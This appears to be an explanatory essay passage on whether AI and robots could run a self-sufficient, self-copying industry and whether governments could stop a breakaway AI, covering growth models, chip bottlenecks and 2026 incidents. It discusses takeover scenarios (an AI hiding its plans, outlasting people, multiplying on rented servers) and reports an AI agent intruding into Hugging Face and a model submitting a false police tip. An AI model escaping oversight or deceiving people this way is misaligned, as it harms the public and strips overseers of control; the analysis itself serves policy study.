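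That calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and the AI that controls the robot. It also assumes the robot works as fast as a person and never stops. A robot that worked at half that speed and spent half its time charging or waiting for repairs would need about five and a half months. This could still be an excellent investment for a company if the robot lasted that long.

Binder also argues that hands aren't the main obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and he considers robot hands better than those. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. However, most amputees still have one natural hand, and a person who drops a screw inside a machine can usually work out how to get it back. Current robots can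 fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but rebuilding a pump is much harder.

There are also very few suitable robots. Factories install more than half a million industrial robots a year, but most are arms that repeat programmed movements. Binder puts current production of the robots that a fully automated economy would need at near zero. In his model, output reaches tens of millions within a few years, but only once AI can do all the mental work that people do.

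The robots would also have to be reliable. A robot that attempted a task once a minute and succeeded 96% of the time would still fail two or three times an hour, and somebody might have to clear up after it.

Whether 96% is good enough depends largely on what happens after a failure. Turyshev's orbital data centre could tolerate about one unresolved operation in 1,000. A robot that fails 4% of the time would meet that standard with two retries, because 0.04³ is about one in 16,000. But this calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. If a bolt has rusted solid, a third attempt will probably fail like the first two. Repairs also involve many steps. With a 96% chance of completing each step and no retries, a robot would finish a 20-step job only 44% of the time.

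A success rate also doesn't show how long a robot can work before it breaks down, or whether another robot can repair it. Those are the most important abilities for a self-sufficient workforce. Until robots can maintain each other, every additional robot creates more maintenance work for people.

### Could an AI outlive people?

A study by the research organisation RAND reached the question of self-sufficiency by asking whether AI could kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

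They concluded that even using all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. They found two possible ways to kill everyone: a combination of engineered diseases that reached even isolated communities, or several hundred million tons of exceptionally powerful greenhouse gases. Either would be extremely difficult to carry out.

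Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating without people. It would need the last ability because it would still have to act against the survivors after society began to collapse.

This last requirement is less demanding than Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. The AI would only have to outlast the remaining people, so it might manage with old chips and a stock of spare parts. But it would need its own electricity from the start, since the public grid could fail within a day of losing its workers. It would also need robots that could keep working where the survivors were hiding.

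An AI that had already taken control might have no reason to hurry. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, argues that such an AI could carry out its plans at any time over billions of years. It could therefore keep people working in its mines and chip factories until robots were ready to replace them. Until then, those workers could cut off its supply of new chips by refusing to work.

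## How fast could a fully automated industry copy itself?

Once robots could do every physical job, a growing industry could build workers for its new factories instead of hiring them. Its growth would then depend on how quickly its factories, mines and power plants could together produce more of themselves.

### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder notes that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

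A toy economy with two industries shows how such a table leads to a growth rate. Suppose the economy has 100 identical machines, which can either make steel or build more machines. A machine in the steelworks makes 6 tons of steel a year. A machine in the machine works builds one new machine a year, using 2 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy grows fastest with this split:

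| | Steelworks | Machine works |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 25 | 75 |
| Steel used per year | none | 150 tons |
| Output per year | 150 tons of steel | 75 machines |

The economy gains 75 machines a year and loses 10, so it grows at a rate of 0.65 a year and doubles in about 13 months. With 80 machines in the machine works, the other 20 would make only 120 tons of steel, enough for 60 new machines. With 50 in the machine works, there would be more than enough steel, but the works would make only 50 new machines. The economy's von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.65.

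People slow this growth in two ways. First, if every machine needs an operator and the population is constant, the 101st machine stands idle. Second, people consume some of what the machines produce. If households took 30 of the 75 new machines for their own use, only 35 would be left after replacing the worn-out ones, and the doubling time would rise to two years.

A real economy has hundreds of industries, but the accounting is the same:

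**x** = A**x** + D**x** + *g*B**x**

**x** lists the yearly output of every industry. A**x** is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a machine. D**x** replaces worn-out equipment, and *g*B**x** is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. The equation leaves nothing for households because it describes the fastest possible growth. Von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that satisfies the equation and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

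### Binder's estimate of one year

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a 2026 series, Binder applied this method to the United States. He used government tables for 2017 that cover 398 sectors, and data on each sector's buildings and equipment, how fast they wear out and how many hours factories run. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work but that production methods otherwise stayed the same. The result is a growth rate for physical output, which he didn't convert into gross domestic product (GDP) because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

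Building machines to replace workers also costs money. Binder again assumed a $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where one server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He calculated that each server could replace about 130 workers.

The table shows his doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the row above.

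| What the estimate includes | Factories keep their current hours | Factories run around the clock, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The result isn't peculiar to American industry, since Binder found comparable rates for other rich countries. In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

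Robots and data centres would together make up only about 2% of output. Binder concludes that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't slow growth significantly. That seems too confident, because in *The AI Industrial Explosion* the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years for factories that run around the clock.

The true cost of computing could also be more than ten times higher. The estimate of 130 workers per server relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the plausible range around that number spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker's job took 100 times as much computing, a $425,000 server would replace only 1.3 workers, and running robots would be far too expensive for many jobs. More efficient chips and software would eventually solve this problem, but an automated industry might have to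 wait for them.

### Oil, ores and electricity

Fast growth would also use up the best mineral deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners now dig up four times as much rock for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This would lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most wiring.

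Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, and constructing enough buildings and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas took five times as much equipment to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning enough of them to power this growth would be disastrous for the climate.

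An automated economy could run on electricity instead. At projected 2030 costs, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.50 per year with nuclear power, which would double output in 1.4 years, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which would double it in 1.5 years. The solar figure is optimistic, because four hours of storage won't keep a factory running all night. Factories could close after dark, but then they would lose much of the benefit of robots that can work around the clock.

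These limits slow the growth of an automated industry but don't stop it. An AI that broke away from its owners, however, would first have to get access to the deposits. Until it controlled a copper mine, for example, the average grade of the world's copper ore would be of little use to it.

### Why the first doubling would take longer

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and a fast-growing economy loses more output to this delay. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials that sit on a building site for two years could instead have gone into machines that more than doubled their output in that time. In Binder's model, an average delay of six months for buildings cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.49.

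The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before the factory opens. A six-month delay therefore means a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

The larger problem at the start is that today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that automated factories need. In the second part of the series, Binder modelled how quickly the United States could change this without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they start small. Energy would take longest, since it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment.

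If factories ran around the clock, new plants opened immediately and consumption stayed at today's level, energy output would double in 2.4 years. If new plants opened after a six-month delay and half of all output was invested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Binder considers four to five years most plausible.

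Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing, which doesn't help make steel. An AI that didn't care about living standards could divert more resources from consumers than Binder's model allows, but those resources would still include far more houses than machine tools.

The same pattern appears in a much simpler model that Binder uses to introduce the subject. It separates a new automated sector from the existing economy. Let *K* be the automated sector's capital, meaning the value of its machines and buildings, and let *g* be its von Neumann growth rate. The existing economy produces *Y* a year, and investors put a share *s* of that into the automated sector. The automated sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows each year by

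*gK* + *sY*.

If *Y* stays constant and the automated sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*. Substituting this into the formula and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*).

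In the United States, *k* is about 3, and about 13% of output goes into buildings and equipment. If all of that investment went to the automated sector and *g* were 0.6, output would double in (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 1.8/0.13), or about 4.5 years. The table gives the doubling time in years for other values.

| Share of output invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
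| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Cutting investment 130-fold, from 13% to 0.1%, less than triples the wait, from 4.5 years to 12.5. The automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output, so outside money matters mostly at the beginning.

### Chip factories

Averages across an economy can hide one industry that can't keep up, and chipmaking is the strongest candidate. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Production capacity for advanced chips is set to grow by about 14% a year. The engineer estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, growth would rise to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. At those rates, capacity would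 double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

The engineer gives several reasons. A new factory takes two to four years to build. ASML's circuit-printing machines take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Leading-edge factories have usually needed one to two years of trial runs to get enough working chips, because a change in step 50 of the process might cause a defect in step 350. AI can analyse the defects faster, but it still has to wait for each run to finish. Robots would add little, because they would mainly take over repairs.

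The engineer knows the industry well but calls the estimate a guess, and companies have already planned most of the new factories in the period it covers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years and a major upgrade of an existing one takes two.

These delays would slow the start of an automated economy much more than its later growth. Suppose a chip factory takes four years to build and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year. When the factory opens, the economy will be e^(0.6 × 4), or about 11, times as large. Builders would have to start about 11 times as many factories as an economy of today's size would need. That might well be affordable if chips remained a small part of total costs. But however much builders spent now, those factories would not open before year four, and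 until then all robots and data centres would have to share the chips that existing factories could make.

Mines pose a similar problem. If a mine takes three years to build and output doubles every year, miners have to plan for an economy eight times as large. They have to find the ore first, which can take a decade.

### Faster ways to build

A one-year doubling time assumes that robots use production methods designed for people. In the third part of his series, Binder's central estimate is that the economy could double every four to eight months with better methods that already exist or that industry used in the past.

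Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This change alone brings the doubling time down to about nine and a half months, and it is the one Binder is most confident in.

Industry could also copy itself faster by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold over 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its working life. It would make more sense to build a flimsier one and replace it.

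Older production methods could also speed up growth. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. This trade-off became a disadvantage when wages rose, but it would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Assuming free labour, the maximum growth rate Binder calculated from the 1947 tables is more than twice the rate from the 2017 tables.

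But the estimate of four to eight months depends on several rough extrapolations. Binder also assumed that permits would take no time and that construction would be as fast as in the best recent projects. An industry would have to replace much of its equipment before it could grow this fast, so the estimate is a poor guide to its first few years.

Davidson and Hadshar had arrived at a similar starting speed a year earlier by much simpler methods, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They describe three stages:

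- **AI-directed human labour.** AI directs people in physical jobs, as in Cotra's example of workers with earpieces. Better workers, better-run firms and former office staff who switch to manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. The number of robots doubles in about a year at first.
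- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things from the bottom up. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones, so doubling times might fall to days or weeks.

The first stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could begin early. During this stage, AI would depend more on human workers, because they would do the work that AI couldn't.

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates for the second stage. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital it used, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it started with. Factories that ran day and night under better management could do it in a year or less. In the other estimate, a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories in a hurry raises this to one or two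 years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one.

These estimates are less reliable than Binder's because value added can include goods such as soft drinks, which can't be used to build a robot factory. Binder's tables show what each industry makes. However, his work isn't fully independent support, since he had suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar.

The forecast of days or weeks depends on how quickly robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The first 18 doublings would take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.19 + 0.09 years, or 5.9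 years. By then there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling in less than a week. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, reaching the same speed would take almost ten years.

This calculation assumes that nothing else holds the robots back. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly and become the bottleneck. Their comparison with living things is also weak. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but neither can make computer chips, as a fully automated industry would have to do to copy itself.

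Binder's fourth part offers a better check on the upper limit, at least for energy. A silicon solar panel in a large plant takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, partly because manufacturers build it to last for decades. Binder designed a system around a thin plastic film that would last only one year. Allowing for transport and the factories that make the film, he found that the system could double in roughly ten days to a month. The film relies on solar materials that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale, and the calculation doesn't cover how fast the rest of the economy could follow. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up.

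### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect far slower growth, because a chain of production can go only as fast as its slowest steps, which they call "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy where companies automate tasks gradually and people remain a bottleneck in the tasks that are left. If software makes up 2% of the economy, for example, an infinite supply of it would make the economy only about 2% richer, because everything else would still be scarce.

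*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites the paper's results that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, machines for all tasks improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in 5.7 years. The critique predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then, which would double the economy in 2.6 years, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

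The two sides are partly measuring different things. Economists usually measure GDP, which includes services such as haircuts, court cases and childcare. If machines made goods almost free while people still cut hair, haircuts would make up a growing share of GDP and hold back its growth. Binder measures physical output, which could double every year even as GDP grew more slowly. Physical output is the more useful measure here, because a self-sufficient AI population would need power plants and chip factories but not services like haircuts.

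Weak links also exist inside industry, and here the economists have a stronger case. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, so the large gains come late. Binder replies that freed workers could take over the remaining tasks, but an AI without people would have no such workers and would need every link automated before its growth could begin.

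The disagreement is therefore mostly about when full automation will come. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research, because machines could then copy themselves. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

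When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, he objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the estimates as forecasts. An input-output table can show that there is enough steel for the next round of machines, but not whether robots will be able to repair those machines, whether investors will pay for them or whether governments will allow them, although Binder argues that bans wouldn't hold.

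*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that nobody should be highly confident in such predictions, because they apply models to conditions in which no one has tested them. It counts growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. Binder's rate of 0.59 means growth of about 80% a year.

Past growth in individual products gives some idea of what is realistic. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Those industries could buy parts, machines and labour from a much larger economy, which a whole economy can't do. But they also had to hire and train people, which an automated economy wouldn't. Two years therefore seems a more cautious guess than one year for the early doublings, even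 if full automation works.

### What a small independent industry could achieve

The simple model so far includes money from investors, which an AI that had broken away from its owners would probably have to do without. With *s* set to zero, only *gK* remains, so the AI's industry grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) in *t* years.

Suppose the AI starts with an industry that produces a millionth as much as the rest of the economy. If the rest of the economy doesn't grow, the AI's industry catches up when e^(*gt*) = 10⁶. At *g* = 0.6, this takes ln(10⁶)/0.6, or about 23 years. Starting with 1% of the economy's output, perhaps by taking over part of an automated industry, would shorten this to 7.7 years.

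Even 23 years is optimistic, because an AI's industry a millionth the size of the American economy would be too small to contain everything it needs. That economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the AI's industry would produce $30 million, which takes about $90 million of capital if *k* is 3. One of ASML's circuit-printing machines costs about $300 million, as *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* notes, and a cutting-edge chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion. The AI would have to buy chips from other companies, so its industry's growth would depend on their willingness to sell.

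The rest of the economy would grow too. If it also grows at 0.6 a year, the AI's industry stays a millionth of its size. If it grows at 0.5 a year, the AI's industry catches up after 138 years.

A more realistic rival would start automating with ordinary investment. If both began at the same time, with *s* = 13%, *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the rival's automated sector would soon produce about 72,000 times as much as the AI's industry, and the ratio would then stay constant. To match the rival's output in the long run, the AI would need a head start of ln(72,000)/0.6, or almost 19 years.

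An independent AI would have an advantage because it wouldn't need to feed or house anyone. In Binder's estimates for factories that run around the clock, an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 0.59 a year, while one that also provides for people grows at 0.32. If the AI's industry grew at the first rate and the rest of the economy at the second, its size relative to the rest of the economy would double every 2.6 years. Starting from a millionth of that size, it would need about 51 years to catch up. Some of its rivals would also reinvest nearly everything, because competition gives companies and countries strong reasons to.

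If growth accelerates as Davidson and Hadshar expect, being small becomes a bigger disadvantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size, but if larger economies grow faster, a lead gets bigger over time. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one starts out twice as large as the other. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, so the larger is 11 times the size of the smaller.

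Forethought discusses two things that could close the gap. Countries that trade with each other grow as one large economy, so a small member can keep pace with the rest. Countries that are behind can also copy inventions instead of making their own, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. An independent AI could copy designs very quickly, perhaps within hours of obtaining them. But to build them, it would have to buy machines, materials and electricity from the larger economy it was trying to outgrow.

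## Could governments stop it in time?

An independent AI can buy chips, machines and electricity from people only while governments allow it. Governments could also order whoever hosts the AI to switch it off. How much time the AI has to evolve therefore depends on how soon officials notice it and whether they then want to stop it.

### How fast governments acted in 2026

The US government took two of the world's most advanced models off the market in one evening. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest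 AI Models Offline* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Most customers were without the models for 19 days.

So once officials decide to act, they can remove a product with hundreds of millions of users within hours. The case is much weaker evidence of how quickly they can spot a real danger. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without any such workaround. The government also knew which company to contact, and Anthropic could switch the models off, whereas nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

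California's dispute with the robotaxi company Waymo went more slowly. On 5 November, three driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November, six days after the first of these incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. But *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. In between, Waymo had paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars and made corrections that were not enough. The ban came 177 days after the May incidents, and it still allowed the cars on city streets.

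Regulators will probably treat automated factories in much the same way, starting with mild measures and giving the owner a chance to fix the problem. But Waymo was easy to regulate because its cars are large, people film them, and the company needs the state's permission to operate.

The third case shows how long an AI's actions can go unnoticed. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model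 had sent it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the tip only then, in their spam.

One harmless form is much easier to miss than a population of AIs that rents servers and moves money, so 81 days may be a poor guide to how long such a population could hide. But this AI's owner checked its records and reported the problem, and an AI without an owner would have nobody to do that.

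The July break-in at Hugging Face came closer to the case of an AI whose owner nobody knows. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems. The company and OpenAI did not trace the agent to OpenAI's models until 21 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. KQED reports that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by itself. A victim can therefore defend itself without waiting for the government or knowing whose AI it is, although it can only remove the AI from its own machines. METR's president spoke at a US Senate hearing on such incidents on 30 September, 76 days after Hugging Face's announcement (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

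How much such delays matter depends on what is growing. The table shows how many times larger a population or industry would become during three of these delays. The eight-day doubling time comes from Ånestrand's scenario of runaway AIs, and the next two come from the earlier examples of AIs that pay for new copies out of their earnings. The last column is for an automated industry.

| Delay | Doubles every 8 days | Every 3 weeks | Every 2.8 months | Every year |
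|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days (Waymo, from 5 November) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 81 days (the false tip) | 1,100 | 14 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 177 days (Waymo, from 18 May) | 4.6 million | 340 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

Nobody has seen independent AIs multiply this fast, and they would run short of servers and customers long before growing 4.6 million-fold. Still, a six-month delay would do little to weaken a government's control over an automated industry, but it could leave the government unable to stop software that copies itself every week or so.

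METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust against active shutdown. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. But nobody can shut down a deployment until someone notices it. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

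### Chips, electricity, permits and factories

Governments can also restrict the physical resources an AI needs, as the United States already does with chips. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip only under licence, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules for advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rules target China, but the same controls could limit what an independent AI can buy or rent.

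Export rules work only if officials know where the chips end up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track shipments and inventories, require chips to report their location, and verify that owners scrap old ones. The last measure could matter a great deal for an independent AI with little money, because it would probably look for second-hand hardware.

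Cutting off the supply of new chips is a slow way to stop an AI that already has some. At the failure rate in Meta's training run, half of the AI's chips would still work after seven years. Cutting off the electricity works much faster, because backup generators have only a day or two of fuel. A grid operator can disconnect one data centre without cutting power to its neighbours, but only if it knows which one the AI is using. If the AI rents a few servers among thousands, the hosting company has to find them first.

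Permits let governments intervene much earlier, before anyone builds the data centre. Residents of many American towns have fought new data centres over noise, water use and electricity bills. Broadband Breakfast reported a plan to end automatic local approval for data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts would power about 2,500 servers, or fewer once cooling is included. The plan would affect the large sites that an automated industry needs, but not an AI running on a dozen rented machines.

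Local opposition is also a weak barrier to the industry as a whole. When residents object to a data centre near their homes, the developer can look for another town. Opponents rarely have reason to care whether the AI inside still needs people. They might delay construction by a year or two, which would be useful if governments used that time to decide what they wanted.

Robot factories would be hard to hide. A factory making a million humanoid robots at 60 kilograms each would have to bring in at least 60,000 tonnes of metal, plastic and electronics. It would also need a building, a grid connection and suppliers whom officials could visit. By contrast, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

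Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites would easily spot a huge national AI project. Burying its data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hiding an entire industry, with its mines and power plants, would be far harder.

But a government could see a factory without knowing what it can do. From above, a plant that needs no workers looks much like one that employs a thousand. Payroll and tax records would show how many people work there, but not whether the factory would stop without them. A government could therefore watch an industry grow for years and miss the point at which it became self-sufficient.

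### Would a ban on full automation hold?

Binder doubts that governments could prevent an automated industry even if they saw it coming, because he expects at least one of them to allow it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. If the whole United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both countries agreed to a ban, they would still have to keep the necessary robots and AI out of every other country indefinitely, while each of those countries knew it could become much richer by allowing them in.

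The argument is strong because one country's defection puts pressure on all the others. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, so other countries would have to join quickly or accept a large military disadvantage.

Binder writes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. However, a country that wanted to start one today would need advanced chips, and very few companies make the machines that produce them. If the countries where those companies operate agreed on a ban, they could refuse to sell to that country. A small country would then have to rely on older chips, smuggled chips or its own chip industry, which would take many years to build. The ban would be much weaker against China, which is already building its own chip industry, and would hardly restrain the United States if it decided to abandon the ban.

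The limited spread of nuclear weapons is a partly encouraging precedent. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties, threats and controls on materials evidently helped. But a country loses no income by not building a bomb, and it would lose a great deal by refusing to automate. Nuclear weapons also have few civilian uses, so a government building them can't easily claim to be doing something else.

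Even a temporary ban could affect the outcome. A ten-year ban would give people ten more years to make AI systems reliable and work out how to stay in control of an automated industry. Binder's argument makes a permanent ban look unlikely, but we can't tell from it how long a temporary one would last.

It also applies only to automation that people want. No country would get rich by letting a runaway AI use its servers without permission, so governments have a common interest in removing one. The exception might be an AI that paid its hosts well or attacked only their enemies. Ransomware gangs have long worked from countries that tolerate them if their victims are abroad, and an independent AI might find refuge the same way.

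### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) think states could restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost every mental task, may either lose control of it and endanger rival states, or keep control and perhaps gain the power to dominate them. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and they probably can, because large data centres are hard to protect. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to try to build superintelligence.

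They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. To keep this from ending in war, they want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each step, put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. Inspections would also help protect data centres that only run consumer services.

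They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would stop once their models showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. Armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so would continue too.

Sabotage works better against one enormous training project than against an automated industry. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and the other at 0.5. The first is 11% ahead after one year and 65% ahead after five. No single month's growth would obviously justify an attack, and a country that waited for certainty would face a stronger opponent. Attacking an automated industry would also mean destroying thousands of factories, mines and power plants, which would be an ordinary war, though disabling a few chip factories might achieve much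 the same.

Deterrence is even less useful against an AI that has already broken away. A state can threaten another state's data centres, but no government controls an AI spread across rented servers in many countries. Hendrycks and colleagues propose denying terrorists chips and model weights, and the same measures would hinder a breakaway AI.

A runaway AI could also set off the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. Hugging Face and OpenAI had every reason to cooperate, and they still took five days to announce jointly where July's intruder had come from. Rival armed forces might not have that long,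 and might not trust each other enough to cooperate.

### Why military rivalry speeds automation

Military planners have as much reason to speed up automation as to sabotage it. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, while needing no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with automated factories could then field more firepower than a populous country without them.

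In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country with twice its rival's GDP could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. They also suggest that authoritarian states might be better at rapid industrial growth, and could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to build human-level AI. A democratic government that believed this, even wrongly, would have a reason to cut short its own safety reviews and planning procedures.

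Rivalry can also lead officials to accept more danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with an AI race, where they fear officials might accept a 10% chance of losing control (about 33,000 times Compton's limit), or even more, if they thought the alternative was defeat.

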